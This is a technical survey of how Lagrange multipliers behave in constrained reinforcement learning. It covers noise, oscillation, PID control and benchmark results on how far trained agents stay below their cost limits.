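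$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda]\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2m}.$$

This is Kingman's bound, which *MAD dispersion measure makes extremal queue analysis simple* (2019) states in its classical form as the variance divided by twice the mean gap. It implies that the average multiplier times the margin is at most ησ²/2, which is a noisy version of complementary slackness. The resulting multiplier has the same form as the one a logarithmic barrier would give.

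Take SafePO's step size of 0.035 and a σ of 5, which would result from averaging 20 episodes whose individual costs have a standard deviation of about 22. The last two columns below are calculations for normally distributed errors:

| Margin | Kingman's bound on the average λ | Average λ with normal errors | Share of updates at which λ is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 25% |
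| 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3% |

Tetteh and Fleming set their multipliers by hand, at about 0.1 for navigation and 20 or more for locomotion. Compared with these values, noise adds very little to the multiplier on a navigation task with a margin of 5, but a noticeable amount with a margin of 1. On a locomotion task, it hardly matters at either margin. Noise therefore penalizes an agent mainly when it is already close to the limit, and the penalty pushes it slightly further away.

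These figures assume a fixed policy, independent errors at different updates, and plain gradient steps for the multiplier, none of which is quite true in training. A positive multiplier would push the policy to lower its cost, which widens the margin and shrinks the multiplier again. Adam would divide each step by a typical gradient size of about 5, so the averages for margins of 1 and 0.1 would be roughly a fifth as large. The last row is also unrealistic for a multiplier that starts at zero, because λ takes on the order of σ²/*m*² updates to approach its long-run average. At a margin of 0.1, that is about 2,500 updates, five times the length of the run.

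Varma and colleagues also show that the length of a queue with little spare capacity follows a nearly exponential distribution. A multiplier near the limit would therefore be more than three times its average in about one update in 20. These occasional bursts of caution may help a policy that learns quickly, but they are as likely to come when caution is useless as when it is useful.

Noise also makes dual restarts less attractive. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* objects that they require knowing exactly whether the constraint is met. When the cost is estimated from episodes, one lucky batch can trigger a restart that zeroes a multiplier the agent still needs. The damage is worse on a binding constraint, such as the limit of 0.20, where a restart would send the delivery robot straight back to route A.

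### A multiplier measured in use

Published multiplier paths for slack constraints are rare. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) provides one useful set. The paper studies networks that adapt to an unfamiliar task using the record of their own earlier episodes, without weight updates. A multiplier reduces the probability of actions with high predicted cost. It starts at zero for each new task and changes after every episode in proportion to that episode's cost minus the budget, up to a maximum $\lambda_{\max}$.

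The multiplier, averaged over tasks, peaked at 0.25 to 0.46 of its maximum and then declined slowly. It peaked within three episodes in the navigation and running tasks, and around the tenth episode in a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. Each task lasted 10 to 50 episodes.

A slow decline after an early peak looks like lag, but the step size makes that explanation unlikely. In one navigation task, PointGoal, budgets averaged 30 and the mean cost was 9.7. An episode with the corresponding margin lowers λ by about 0.41 of its maximum, enough to remove most or all of the peak at once. The same calculation gives 0.23 to 0.36 for the other four environments. A leftover price should therefore vanish within about two such episodes. (The comparison is approximate, because the costs come from test tasks and the multiplier paths from training tasks.)

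New violations probably account for most of the slow decline. Some tasks had budgets small enough to bind, and each update used a single episode, which made the measurements very noisy. If single-episode costs in PointGoal had a standard deviation of 20, Kingman's bound would allow an average multiplier of up to 0.2 of its maximum from noise alone. The published curves average over many budgets, so they can't show how often the multiplier reached zero on a task with a generous budget.

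Kwon and colleagues also ran the same networks with λ held at zero, and the mean cost was already below the mean budget in all five environments. Turning the multiplier on lowered the mean cost further in four, most clearly in CarGoal, another navigation task. There, the mean cost fell from 14.3 to 11.8 and the success rate fell from 51 to 46 per cent. In Ant, where a four-legged robot runs under a hidden speed limit, the mean cost rose from 3.5 to 4.1.

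A multiplier can therefore make a policy more cautious even when the average episode is well within budget, but it doesn't do so reliably. The CarGoal result isn't clear evidence of a positive multiplier on a slack constraint, because a fifth of episodes there exceeded their budgets even with λ at zero, and the multiplier was at least partly responding to those episodes.

### Caution that outlasts the price

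The weights in that study never changed, so whenever λ returned to zero, only the record of its earlier episodes could make a network depart from its original policy. In ordinary training the multiplier affects the weights, so what the agent learned while λ was high can persist after λ returns to zero.

The simplest case is the quieter variant of route A, which has a reward of 10 and 0.05 expected collisions. Suppose the robot has already found both versions when λ is 12. The quieter one scores 9.4 and the original 6.4, so the robot learns to take the quieter one. Its expected collisions are 0.35 below the limit, which brings λ to zero in 69 updates. Both versions then score 10, so the robot gains nothing by switching back and may well keep its low collision rate for the rest of training.

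The outcome depends on when the robot discovers the quieter variant. If λ has already reached zero, the robot has no reason to switch. A robot that complied from the start never had a positive multiplier to learn from, so a robot that violated the constraint early on could end up with the safer final policy.

Learned caution can persist even when it reduces reward. Suppose the robot chooses between routes A and B with a softmax policy, which converts an adjustable score for each route into a probability. A long period with a high λ has reduced the probability of A to one in a thousand. Once λ is zero, A earns 2 more than B, but policy gradient updates are proportional to how often the robot takes A, so they start out tiny. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the two routes become equally likely after about 250 updates. If A earned only 0.01 more, it would take about 50,000. Fan and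 colleagues complain about policies that get stuck well inside the limit once the multiplier is zero, and this robot's policy is an example. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much the designer values the safety margin.

But nothing in training preserves this caution. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. With λ at zero, the bonus would make the robot take both versions of route A about equally often, raising its expected collisions from 0.05 to about 0.17. Random errors in the gradients can also move a policy between options of equal reward. If the riskier option has even a slightly higher reward, the policy will shift to it if training continues long enough.

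Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their agent, UCP, takes its cost budget as an input, so one trained policy can work under different budgets. They tested UCP and several variants on tasks where simulated robots run under a speed limit. Returns were generally similar at every budget, and in some tasks larger budgets led to lower returns. A cautious policy would therefore have given up very little return on these tasks.

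In most of these tasks the agents used up the budget anyway, running at unsafe speeds early in the episode and then switching to safer behaviour, so their costs closely matched the budgets. This counts against the idea that learned caution usually persists where it sacrifices little reward. The evidence is indirect because UCP penalises only cost above the budget, so the agents had little pressure to learn low-cost behaviour below it.

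### Limits of zero

A limit of zero is the only case in which the multiplier λ never comes down. If costs can't be negative, no policy can have a cost below the limit, so the multiplier update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of zero collisions and takes route C. Its 0.01 expected collisions raise λ by 0.005 at every update. After 100,000 updates, λ reaches 500 and the robot switches to staying in the depot, where it has no collisions. λ then remains at 500. This doesn't contradict complementary slackness, since the robot's margin is exactly zero and the constraint isn't slack. But λ now depends little on the current policy. Two robots that both stay in the depot could have very different multipliers, depending on how many collisions each had in early training.

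The same thing can happen under a limit that looks generous. UCP constrains the average excess over the budget, not the average cost, and requires that excess to be zero. Under a budget of 25, an episode with a cost of 10 has zero excess, just like an episode with a cost of 25, so it adds no margin that could lower the multiplier λ. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore subtract a small tolerance ε from the measured excess, which lets λ fall when the excess is smaller than ε.

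They tested the effect on one navigation task, CarGoal1, with five training runs per setting. Each cell gives the return and then the mean cost:

| Tolerance ε | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 / 0.8 | 26.8 / 1.1 | 31.7 / 4.7 | 32.8 / 10.0 |
| 0.000001 | 26.2 / 1.5 | 30.1 / 2.2 | 32.2 / 6.4 | 33.3 / 11.0 |
| 0.0001 | 28.4 / 1.8 | 31.2 / 2.5 | 33.0 / 7.1 | 33.9 / 11.5 |

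Moghimi and Ávila Pires explain that with no tolerance, training can't undo the early increases in the multiplier, and the policy ends up too conservative. At a budget of zero, the agent with no tolerance had a return 15 units lower and a mean cost 1 unit lower than the agent with the largest tolerance. At a budget of 25, the differences were small and the confidence intervals for cost overlapped. The lasting increase in the multiplier apparently matters most when the budget is tight, perhaps because early violations are then more frequent.

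It is surprising that a tolerance of one millionth helped so much, because with a plain update it could lower λ by at most a millionth of the step size each time, far too little to reverse any real increase. One possible explanation is an optimiser that rescales small gradients, as Adam does. The agent without a tolerance did become more cautious, as a multiplier that stays positive is supposed to make it, but it still didn't meet the budget of zero and lost more than half of its return.

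## Whether oscillation around a binding limit leaves any margin

When a limit binds, the optimal multiplier is positive, so the multiplier can't settle at zero. Cost and multiplier often oscillate around their optimal values, with the cost above the limit for part of each swing and below it for the rest. Whether this leaves any margin depends on how the time below the limit compares with the time above it, and on which policies from training the designer keeps.

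### Why cost and multiplier swing

Suppose the limit is 0.20 and the delivery robot chooses between routes A and B, taking A with probability *p*. The two routes tie at λ = 10. If the robot starts mostly on A, λ rises while expected collisions exceed 0.20. By the time expected collisions fall to 0.20, λ is well above 10, so the robot keeps shifting towards B and expected collisions drop below the limit. λ then falls, but the robot doesn't start shifting back towards A until λ is below 10.

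Stooke and colleagues explain such swings with an equation that John Platt and Alan Barr derived in 1988. Treat training as continuous, write θ for the policy's parameters, and let α be the multiplier's learning rate relative to the policy's. The two updates become

$$\dot\theta=\nabla J_R-\lambda\nabla J_C,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\,(J_C-d),$$

where a dot means a rate of change. Differentiating the first equation again brings in the rate of change of λ, which the second equation supplies. The result is

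$$\ddot\theta+A\dot\theta+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\,\nabla J_C=0,\qquad A=\lambda\nabla^2J_C-\nabla^2J_R.$$

A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that training settles on a policy that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, which means friction slows the motion in every direction.

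The friction comes from curvature in the reward and the cost. For the robot on routes A and B, both are straight lines in *p*, so there is no friction and the equation reduces to

$$\ddot p+0.04\,\alpha\,(p-0.5)=0.$$

The robot would swing around the fair coin forever. The robot that chooses its speed *x* behaves differently. It earns 2*x* − *x*² and has 0.3*x* expected collisions, so under a limit of 0.20 its best speed is 2/3, and its equation is

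$$\ddot x+2\dot x+0.09\,\alpha\,\big(x-\tfrac23\big)=0.$$

The curved reward provides friction, so this robot always settles. It overshoots on the way only if α is above about 11.

When the cost oscillates steadily around its limit, the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind it. The multiplier rises fastest when the cost is highest and peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues found this delay when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200. Control engineers associate it with badly tuned integral control. A heater that added up past errors in the same way would still be at full power when the room reached the right temperature.

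If every reward-maximising policy has a constraint cost strictly below the limit, the oscillation can't last, because any remaining multiplier falls to zero, removing the penalty that sustains it.

### The average over a full cycle

A short calculation shows how much margin the swings can leave. Because of the floor at zero, each update leaves the multiplier at least as high as the plain sum would:

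$$\lambda_{k+1}\;\ge\;\lambda_k+\eta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

Adding up *N* updates and dividing by η*N* gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_N-\lambda_0}{\eta N}.$$

The left-hand side is the average violation during training. If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training goes on, so the average cost can't stay above the limit. If λ never reaches zero, the two sides are equal, and the average cost equals the limit over a full cycle because λ returns to its starting value. The average cost can be lower than the limit only if λ spends part of the cycle at zero, where further margin no longer reduces λ.

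An upper bound on λ has the opposite effect to the floor. Violations that occur while λ is at its upper bound cannot raise λ further, so the average cost can end up above the limit.

Suppose the robot reacts to the multiplier with a delay, switching routes only some number of updates after λ passes 10. With the limit at 0.20 and η = 10, each update on A raises λ by 1 and each update on B lowers it by 1, down to zero. The following figures are calculated from these rules:

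| Delay (updates) | Range of λ | Updates per cycle on A / on B | Average collisions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 15 | 10 / 10 | 0.200 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 0 to 20 | 20 / 20 | 0.200 | 9.00 |
| 15 | 0 to 25 | 25 / 30 | 0.191 | 8.91 |
| 40 | 0 to 50 | 50 / 80 | 0.177 | 8.77 |

The swings leave no average margin at delays up to 10. Longer delays leave some, because the robot is still on B after λ has reached zero. Even with an extremely long delay, the average would not fall below about 0.167. The robot also gives up the usual amount of reward for this margin, since a limit of 0.191 would have given it the same average reward without swings.

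However, a designer normally keeps a single policy rather than the average. In the first two rows, training is equally likely to stop on route A, which exceeds the limit by 0.10, or route B, which has a margin of 0.10. With a delay of 40, B is more likely, but the robot still ends up on A in 5 cases out of 13.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object to judging safety by such averages because an agent can make up for a violation in one episode by being safer than necessary in another. They call this "cancellation of errors" and count only the violations. By that measure, the robot with a delay of 5 accumulates a total of about 50 over 1,000 updates, while the ordinary sum stays near zero.

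Their own algorithm keeps total violations over *K* episodes to roughly the order of √*K*, so the share of episodes that exceed the limit by some fixed amount shrinks as *K* grows. But the algorithm must be given a starting policy that is already known to be strictly safe, such as driving a car slowly and well inside a race track, along with the size of that policy's margin.

### Oscillation on purpose

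Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the oscillation in λ. Their agent receives λ as an input, along with the state of its environment, and learns a good policy for every value of λ. After training, the multiplier updates continue, and the agent changes its behaviour as λ changes. The delivery robot would learn to take A when λ is below 10 and B when it is above. It could then stay at 0.20 on average by switching between the two, without choosing at random.

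They prove that the long-run average then meets the limit with probability one, and that the average reward is at most η*B*²/2 below the optimum, where *B* is the largest possible gap between a single measured cost and the limit. If the robot has at most one collision per delivery, *B* is 0.8, and with η = 0.1 it loses at most 0.032. The guarantee applies only while λ keeps being updated, because with λ frozen the robot takes the same route every time.

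This agent switches quickly because it has nothing to relearn. In their example of an agent that must divide its time among three places, ordinary primal-dual training was much slower. After about 382,000 rounds, one multiplier passed the value at which the policy should have changed, but the policy did not change until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violations larger.

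A second experiment shows that oscillation can also persist under a slack constraint when policies earn equal reward. An agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs, on average by a wide margin. The requirements took up only half of its time and nothing else earned a reward, so the optimal multipliers were zero. But with every multiplier at zero, the agent has no reason to visit any region, so the multipliers have to keep rising from zero and falling back. The margin did not reduce the agent's reward, and it would probably shrink if another activity earned one.

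### PID control

Stooke and colleagues reduce the swings by changing how the multiplier responds to cost. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering, adds two terms to the running sum. Let Δ be the current violation, $J_C-d$, and *I* the running sum of violations, with a floor at zero. The multiplier is then

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\,J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\big),$$

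where $J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is an earlier measurement of the cost and the three gains *K* set the strength of each term.

The integral term is the ordinary multiplier. Without it, the robot would have to keep violating the limit to sustain a positive λ. For example, with a proportional term alone and a gain of 200, a multiplier of 10 would require the robot to exceed the limit by 0.05.

The proportional term responds to the current violation and falls to zero when the violation does. It adds friction to the spring equation, even for the robot on routes A and B, whose equation otherwise has none. It does not encourage margin, because Δ is negative below the limit and the term then lowers the multiplier.

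The derivative term responds to rising costs, even below the limit. Suppose the robot's expected collisions rise from 0.05 to 0.10 under a limit of 0.20, with *I* at zero, $K_P=1$ and $K_D=10$. The proportional term contributes −0.10 and the derivative term 0.50, so λ is 0.40 although the robot has a margin of 0.10. If the cost then stays at 0.10, λ returns to zero, because the derivative term penalizes only the increase. In tests where Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, the derivative term made the cost rise more gradually. They suggest this approach for supervised systems, where a slow rise leaves time to intervene.

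PID control doesn't change the average over a cycle. The sum *I* follows the same rule as the ordinary multiplier, so the average violation is at most the change in *I* divided by the number of updates. Once the policy settles with *I* above zero, its cost equals the limit.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, where the ordinary multiplier produced overshoot or oscillation in most of the tasks. Increasing the integral gain alone removed the swings but lowered the return, apparently because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping the return high, and gave the best results on that benchmark at the time. Their safety score adds up violations, so staying further below the limit does not improve it.

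A penalty inside the safe region can also depend on the level of the cost instead of its change. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier is zero below the limit and as large as allowed above it. They replace this jump with a smooth response. Their multiplier is positive whenever the sum of two cost averages, one plain and one weighted toward high-reward episodes, exceeds the limit. If all episodes have the same cost, the two averages are equal, so the multiplier becomes positive once the cost passes half the limit.

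Under a limit of 0.40, the robot on route A would then have a positive multiplier despite its margin of 0.10. If the two averages are equal and the strength of the response is 10, λ is 10 × (0.30 + 0.30 − 0.40) = 2, enough to make the robot prefer the quieter variant of route A. This penalty lasts as long as the cost stays at that level, unlike the derivative term. But the method no longer solves the original problem exactly, and Yu and colleagues' bound on the lost reward grows with the strength of the response.

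### Fast multipliers and resonance

Convergence proofs for CMDPs usually assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to an almost constant penalty. Common software does the opposite. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) reports that the multiplier's default step size was 167 times larger than the policy's in OpenAI's original programs and 117 times larger in OmniSafe and SafePO. Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds on the effective difference in speed. Implementations use a fast multiplier because a slow one leaves violations uncorrected for a long time.

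Near a binding optimum, let *a* be the curvature that provides the friction, *c* the rate at which cost changes with the policy, and *r* the ratio of the two step sizes. Training oscillates when

$$r>\frac{a^2}{4c^2}.$$

For the robot that chooses its speed, *a* is 2 and *c* is 0.3, so the threshold is again about 11. The robot would oscillate at a ratio of 117, but not if the multiplier were slower than the policy. Friction would still make the oscillations die out.

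In a changing environment they may not. In Baelde's example, an advertiser bids under a daily budget, and the same bid buys a different amount of advertising at 3 a.m. than at 9 p.m. The multiplier responds to actual spending, but the policy usually learns from a cost critic, a network that predicts costs from past data and so reacts late to such changes. The two updates then imply different sizes for the effect of a policy change on cost, and the difference rises and falls with the time of day.

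If it does so at about twice the frequency of the natural swing, each cycle can add to the last, much as a child can build up a swing's motion by standing and squatting twice per swing. Engineers call this parametric resonance. To first order, it overcomes the friction when the relative size of the disagreement exceeds

$$\frac{2a}{c\sqrt r}.$$

A faster multiplier therefore tolerates less disagreement. In Baelde's calculations with *a* and *c* both equal to 1, the threshold was about 18 per cent at *r* = 100, compared with about 195 per cent at *r* = 1.

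Baelde tested this on a version of SAC-Lagrangian, using a task with a single decision, a cost limit of 0.3 and an optimal multiplier of 0.7. The action's effect on the cost varied by 40 per cent in either direction. At *r* = 100 and the predicted frequency, all ten training runs locked into large swings at half the environment's frequency, but none did at *r* = 10.

The average cost matched the prediction from the sum over a cycle. The swings were large enough to hold λ at zero for a quarter of the time, and the average cost ended slightly below the limit, by between 0.002 and 0.040 across the settings tested at *r* = 100. The return fell by about 8 per cent, from 0.248 in a steady environment to 0.227 at the resonance. Oscillation therefore left some margin here, but only with a multiplier that repeatedly reached zero.

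Baelde predicted that a PID agent would lock in at least six of ten runs at that frequency, but it locked in none. Across five frequencies it locked in 2 runs out of 50, compared with 29 for the ordinary multiplier. Baelde attributes the error to the floor at zero, which the theory leaves out. The theory also seems to conflict with Stooke and colleagues' finding that a larger integral gain reduces oscillation. Baelde suggests that the disturbances in their tasks had a fixed frequency, and that the natural frequency of oscillation rose above it as the gain increased, but hasn't tested this.

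The remedy that worked in every run was to give both updates the same information. An agent whose critic knew the phase of the environment's cycle locked in none of 75 runs. In most software, the simplest way to give both updates the same information is to update the multiplier from the critic's estimate. Training then holds the estimated cost at the limit, so any lasting error in the critic moves the true cost off the limit by the same amount. The robot ends with a margin of 0.02 if the critic's estimates are 0.02 too high, and exceeds the limit by 0.02 if they are 0.02 too low, which several of the studies of learned costs suggest is more common.

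### Methods whose last policy converges

Most guarantees for primal-dual training apply to a mixture of all the policies it produced. Lu and colleagues point out that using the mixture requires storing every policy and picking one at random, and that the chosen policy may seriously violate the constraint. In practice people use the last policy, and the ordinary method has no such guarantee for it.

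With gradient steps of a fixed size, the swings can grow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives an example in which the objective is a product of the two players' choices, like the robot's objective on routes A and B. When both players update at the same time, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the step size times the strength of the coupling. With *s* = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. The average can still converge while the individual policies spiral outwards.

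Regularisation can stop the oscillation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a term τλ²/2 that pulls the multiplier towards zero. The last policy then converges, but not quite to the original solution, because the multiplier settles where the constraint violation equals τλ. With τ = 0.001 and λ near 10, the robot would settle at about 0.21 collisions, slightly over the limit of 0.20. To avoid violations, Ding and colleagues train against a stricter limit, so the designer has to choose whatever margin the robot needs.

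Their other method, an optimistic one, assumes that the next violation will resemble the last and adjusts in advance. The language-model paper uses the same idea. Apart from the floor at zero, the multiplier that guides its policy is the running sum of violations with the latest one counted twice, which is equivalent to a proportional and an integral term of equal strength. Its policy update uses a similar prediction. Ding and colleagues prove that their version converges to an exact optimum, with no leftover violation and no added margin.

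The augmented Lagrangian of Lu and colleagues also changes how the multiplier falls. The update halves λ whenever the margin exceeds λ/β, where β is the strength of the quadratic term. A multiplier of 10 on a very slack constraint would be about 0.01 after ten updates. The multiplier stays constant only if it or the margin is zero, which is complementary slackness. In a small grid task, this method converged smoothly while an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating.

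*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from October 2026, starts with dual descent, which solves the policy problem almost completely before each change in the multiplier. The entropy bonus makes the best policy for each λ unique, so the final multiplier is enough to recover a policy. Solving so many policy problems is slow, but the paper shows that one policy update per multiplier update also works. The proof for that version uses a multiplier step size proportional to ε⁴ to bring reward loss and constraint violation down to the order of ε. The guarantee therefore relies on a very slow multiplier, while the library defaults use a fast one.

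These theorems bound how much reward the last policy loses and how far it exceeds the limit, but none of them guarantees a margin. For the delivery robot, success means a policy that chooses A or B with equal probability and has 0.20 expected collisions. That policy is safer than the one left by a training run that happens to stop on A, but less safe than if the run had stopped on B.

Language-model developers also release a single model from the end of training. For neural networks, the optimistic method is only guaranteed to end near the optimum, and how near depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. If the safety constraint binds, the released model could end up slightly on either side of the limit.

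## How much margin trained agents keep in experiments

In the largest set of tests, agents trained with an ordinary multiplier finished about 8 per cent below their cost limit on average. This margin is usually smaller than the differences between repeated training runs of the same agent. Nearly all the limits also bind, so the tests provide little evidence about slack ones.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In four, a simple robot drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, the simulated runners Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant move as fast as they can under a speed limit.

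For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They then set two cost limits per task and compared three methods at each: the standard multiplier update, a PID update, and the fixed multiplier that seemed best for that limit. With ten runs per setting, this came to 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. Costs and returns are averages over the last 5 per cent of training.

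### The measured frontiers

Plotting return against cost for the 25 fixed multipliers estimates each task's return-cost frontier. The circle task's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond it. The button task's frontier has a roughly constant slope. Hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, fairly flat from there to 300, and then steep again.

The true frontier over all policies is concave, so Hopper's curve can't be that frontier. Training must have fallen short of the best possible return in the flat middle of the curve, although smoothing over very different runs may also have distorted the curve.

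In these experiments, Spoor and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by β, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient, so the penalty in reward per unit of cost is λβ rather than λ. For the delivery robot choosing between routes A and B, β is 2/0.20 = 10, so the two routes tie at λ = 1 instead of λ = 10.

With exact gradients, this scaling would make a fixed multiplier nearly useless for reaching a particular cost. At a binding optimum, the reward gradient equals the true multiplier times the cost gradient, so β equals the true multiplier and λ must be 1, whatever the limit. The robot would always end on A if λ were slightly below 1 and on B if it were slightly above. Noise in real gradients softens this effect, but the effect may help explain why the fixed multipliers gave scattered results. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the chosen multiplier led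 to an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428.

### Final costs against the limit

The table gives average final costs for the two automatic updates. The unconstrained costs come from a separate benchmark in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the tasks. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports these costs as multiples of 25, so they are multiplied by 25 here.

| Task | Unconstrained cost | Lower limit | Standard / PID | Higher limit | Standard / PID |
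|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 203 | 10 | 9.6 / 4.1 | 25 | 19.9 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 48 | 10 | 9.1 / 27.5 | 25 | 25.5 / 30.8 |
| Button | 152 | 10 | 7.8 / 15.6 | 25 | 26.7 / 24.9 |
| Push | 58 | 10 | 8.9 / 10.7 | 25 | 25.4 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 550 | 25 | 24.5 / 26.6 | 400 | 358 / 347 |
| Walker2d | 903 | 25 | 22.6 / 29.8 | 400 | 382 / 418 |
| HalfCheetah | 919 | 25 | 22.3 / 16.8 | 400 | 315 / 387 |
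| Ant | 958 | 25 | 27.8 / 18.6 | 400 | 323 / 377 |

The standard update ended below the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and its final cost averaged 92 per cent of the limit. The PID update ended below the limit in 9 settings, and its final cost averaged 108 per cent of the limit. Without one bad result, on the goal task with a limit of 10, the PID average would be 97 per cent.

In 10 of the 12 settings where the standard update left a margin, the standard deviation across runs was larger than the margin. Averaging over ten runs reduces this noise, but only the margins for Button with a limit of 10 and Hopper with a limit of 400 are clearly too large to be chance. The costs for Goal and Button with a limit of 25 are fairly clearly above the limit. Together, the 16 settings suggest a small overall margin, since the standard error of the 92 per cent average is about 2.5 points if the settings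 are independent.

However, a designer usually deploys the result of one run. On Walker2d with a limit of 25, the standard update's costs averaged 22.6 with a standard deviation of 5.6. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, about one run in three exceeds the limit.

Some of the averages probably include runs with much higher costs. The PID agents on HalfCheetah had an average cost of 16.8 and a standard deviation of 28.3. Since costs can't be negative, at least one run must have been far above the average. For instance, nine runs near 8 and one near 97 would produce these figures. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train against stricter limits for this reason, but they don't test it.

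### Few tests of a slack limit

All 16 limits in the table are below the unconstrained agent's cost, so all of them appear to bind. In the wider *Safety-Gymnasium* benchmark, unconstrained agents also exceeded the limit of 25 in all 26 single-agent tasks, with costs 1.3 to 38 times the limit.

An unconstrained agent's cost doesn't show conclusively whether a limit binds, because that agent may not have found the policy with the highest reward. On the push task, one multiplier method met the limit and got over five times as much reward as the unconstrained agent, so the unconstrained agent is a poor guide to what the best policy would do there. The limit of 10 probably does bind on this task, since Spoor and colleagues' agents got much more reward with a limit of 25.

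The Point Goal test by Sootla and colleagues is a rare exception because its limit is slightly above the unconstrained cost. For future work, Spoor and colleagues recommend a limit of 150 on the button task, close to the average cost of 152 for unconstrained agents. None of the limits they recommend is clearly slack.

### Margin that would have cost nothing

Under some of the binding limits, agents used extra allowance that brought them little reward. With the standard update, the Hopper agent earned a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5 under the limit of 25, and the same return at a cost of 358 under the limit of 400. The policy it learned under the lower limit would have left a margin of about 375 under the higher one with no loss of return, but training ended with a margin of 42.

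Ant did worse on both counts under the looser limit:

| Ant's update | Return / cost, limit 25 | Return / cost, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,387 / 27.8 | 2,727 / 323 |
| PID | 3,332 / 18.6 | 2,204 / 377 |

These agents hadn't found the best policy for a cost limit of 400, since the low-cost policies also met that limit and earned more reward. Runs under that limit varied widely, and some evidently failed badly. The results still count against the hope that agents keep a margin whenever doing so loses no reward.

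On the circle task, agents with a fixed multiplier earned a return of 45.2 at a cost of 4.8. PID agents with a cost limit of 25 earned about 2 per cent more, 46.1, but came close to the limit with a cost of 23.4.

### Larger margins in shorter runs

Other benchmarks report much larger margins, often after less training. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, gives costs and returns for PPO-Lagrangian after 10 million steps with a limit of 25. Here they are beside the longer runs of Spoor and colleagues:

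| Task | Return / cost, 10 million steps | Return / cost, 35 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,387 / 27.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,946 / 3.4 | 2,746 / 22.3 |
| Hopper | 962 / 14.0 | 1,683 / 24.5 |
| Walker2d | 2,982 / 13.5 | 3,128 / 22.6 |

The average cost is 43 per cent of the limit after the shorter runs and 97 per cent after the longer ones. This would fit a margin that disappears as training continues, but the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. For example, Spoor and colleagues rescale the gradients and measure costs during training, whereas OmniSafe evaluates the agents afterwards.

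Some margins exist only because the agent failed to learn the task. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lagrangian finished below the limit on 19 of 26 tasks, at an average of 77 per cent of it. But on eight tasks the agent earned less than 15 per cent of the unconstrained return, and on five of these its cost was close to zero, since a robot that hardly moves rarely hits anything. On the other 18 tasks the average cost was 92 per cent of the limit, the same as in the longer runs.

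On two navigation tasks where unconstrained agents had high costs, PPO-Lagrangian kept no noticeable margin. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as always converging to the cost threshold.

### Sensitivity to the controller's settings

The settings of the multiplier update can matter more than any of these margins. OmniSafe's *Case Study* attributes PPO-Lagrangian's large cost swings to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. PID control adds more settings.

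Zhang and colleagues varied the derivative gain of a PID agent on a task where a simulated car pushes a box. Its average cost during training was 35 with a gain of 1, 47 with 0.1, 35 with 0.01 and 121 with 0.001. All four costs exceed the limit of 25, and the agents earned almost no reward. The cost did not rise or fall steadily with the gain, so a designer could not tell from these results which way to adjust it.

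Their own method estimates disturbances in the cost and adjusts the multiplier to cancel them. On Swimmer and Hopper, its final policies had costs between 8 and 19, compared with 19 to 48 for PID. They also earned more reward in three of the four comparisons. The method steers the cost along a path that ends at the limit, so its theory doesn't predict a lasting margin. The runs lasted only 4 million steps, so the agents may not have reached the limit yet.

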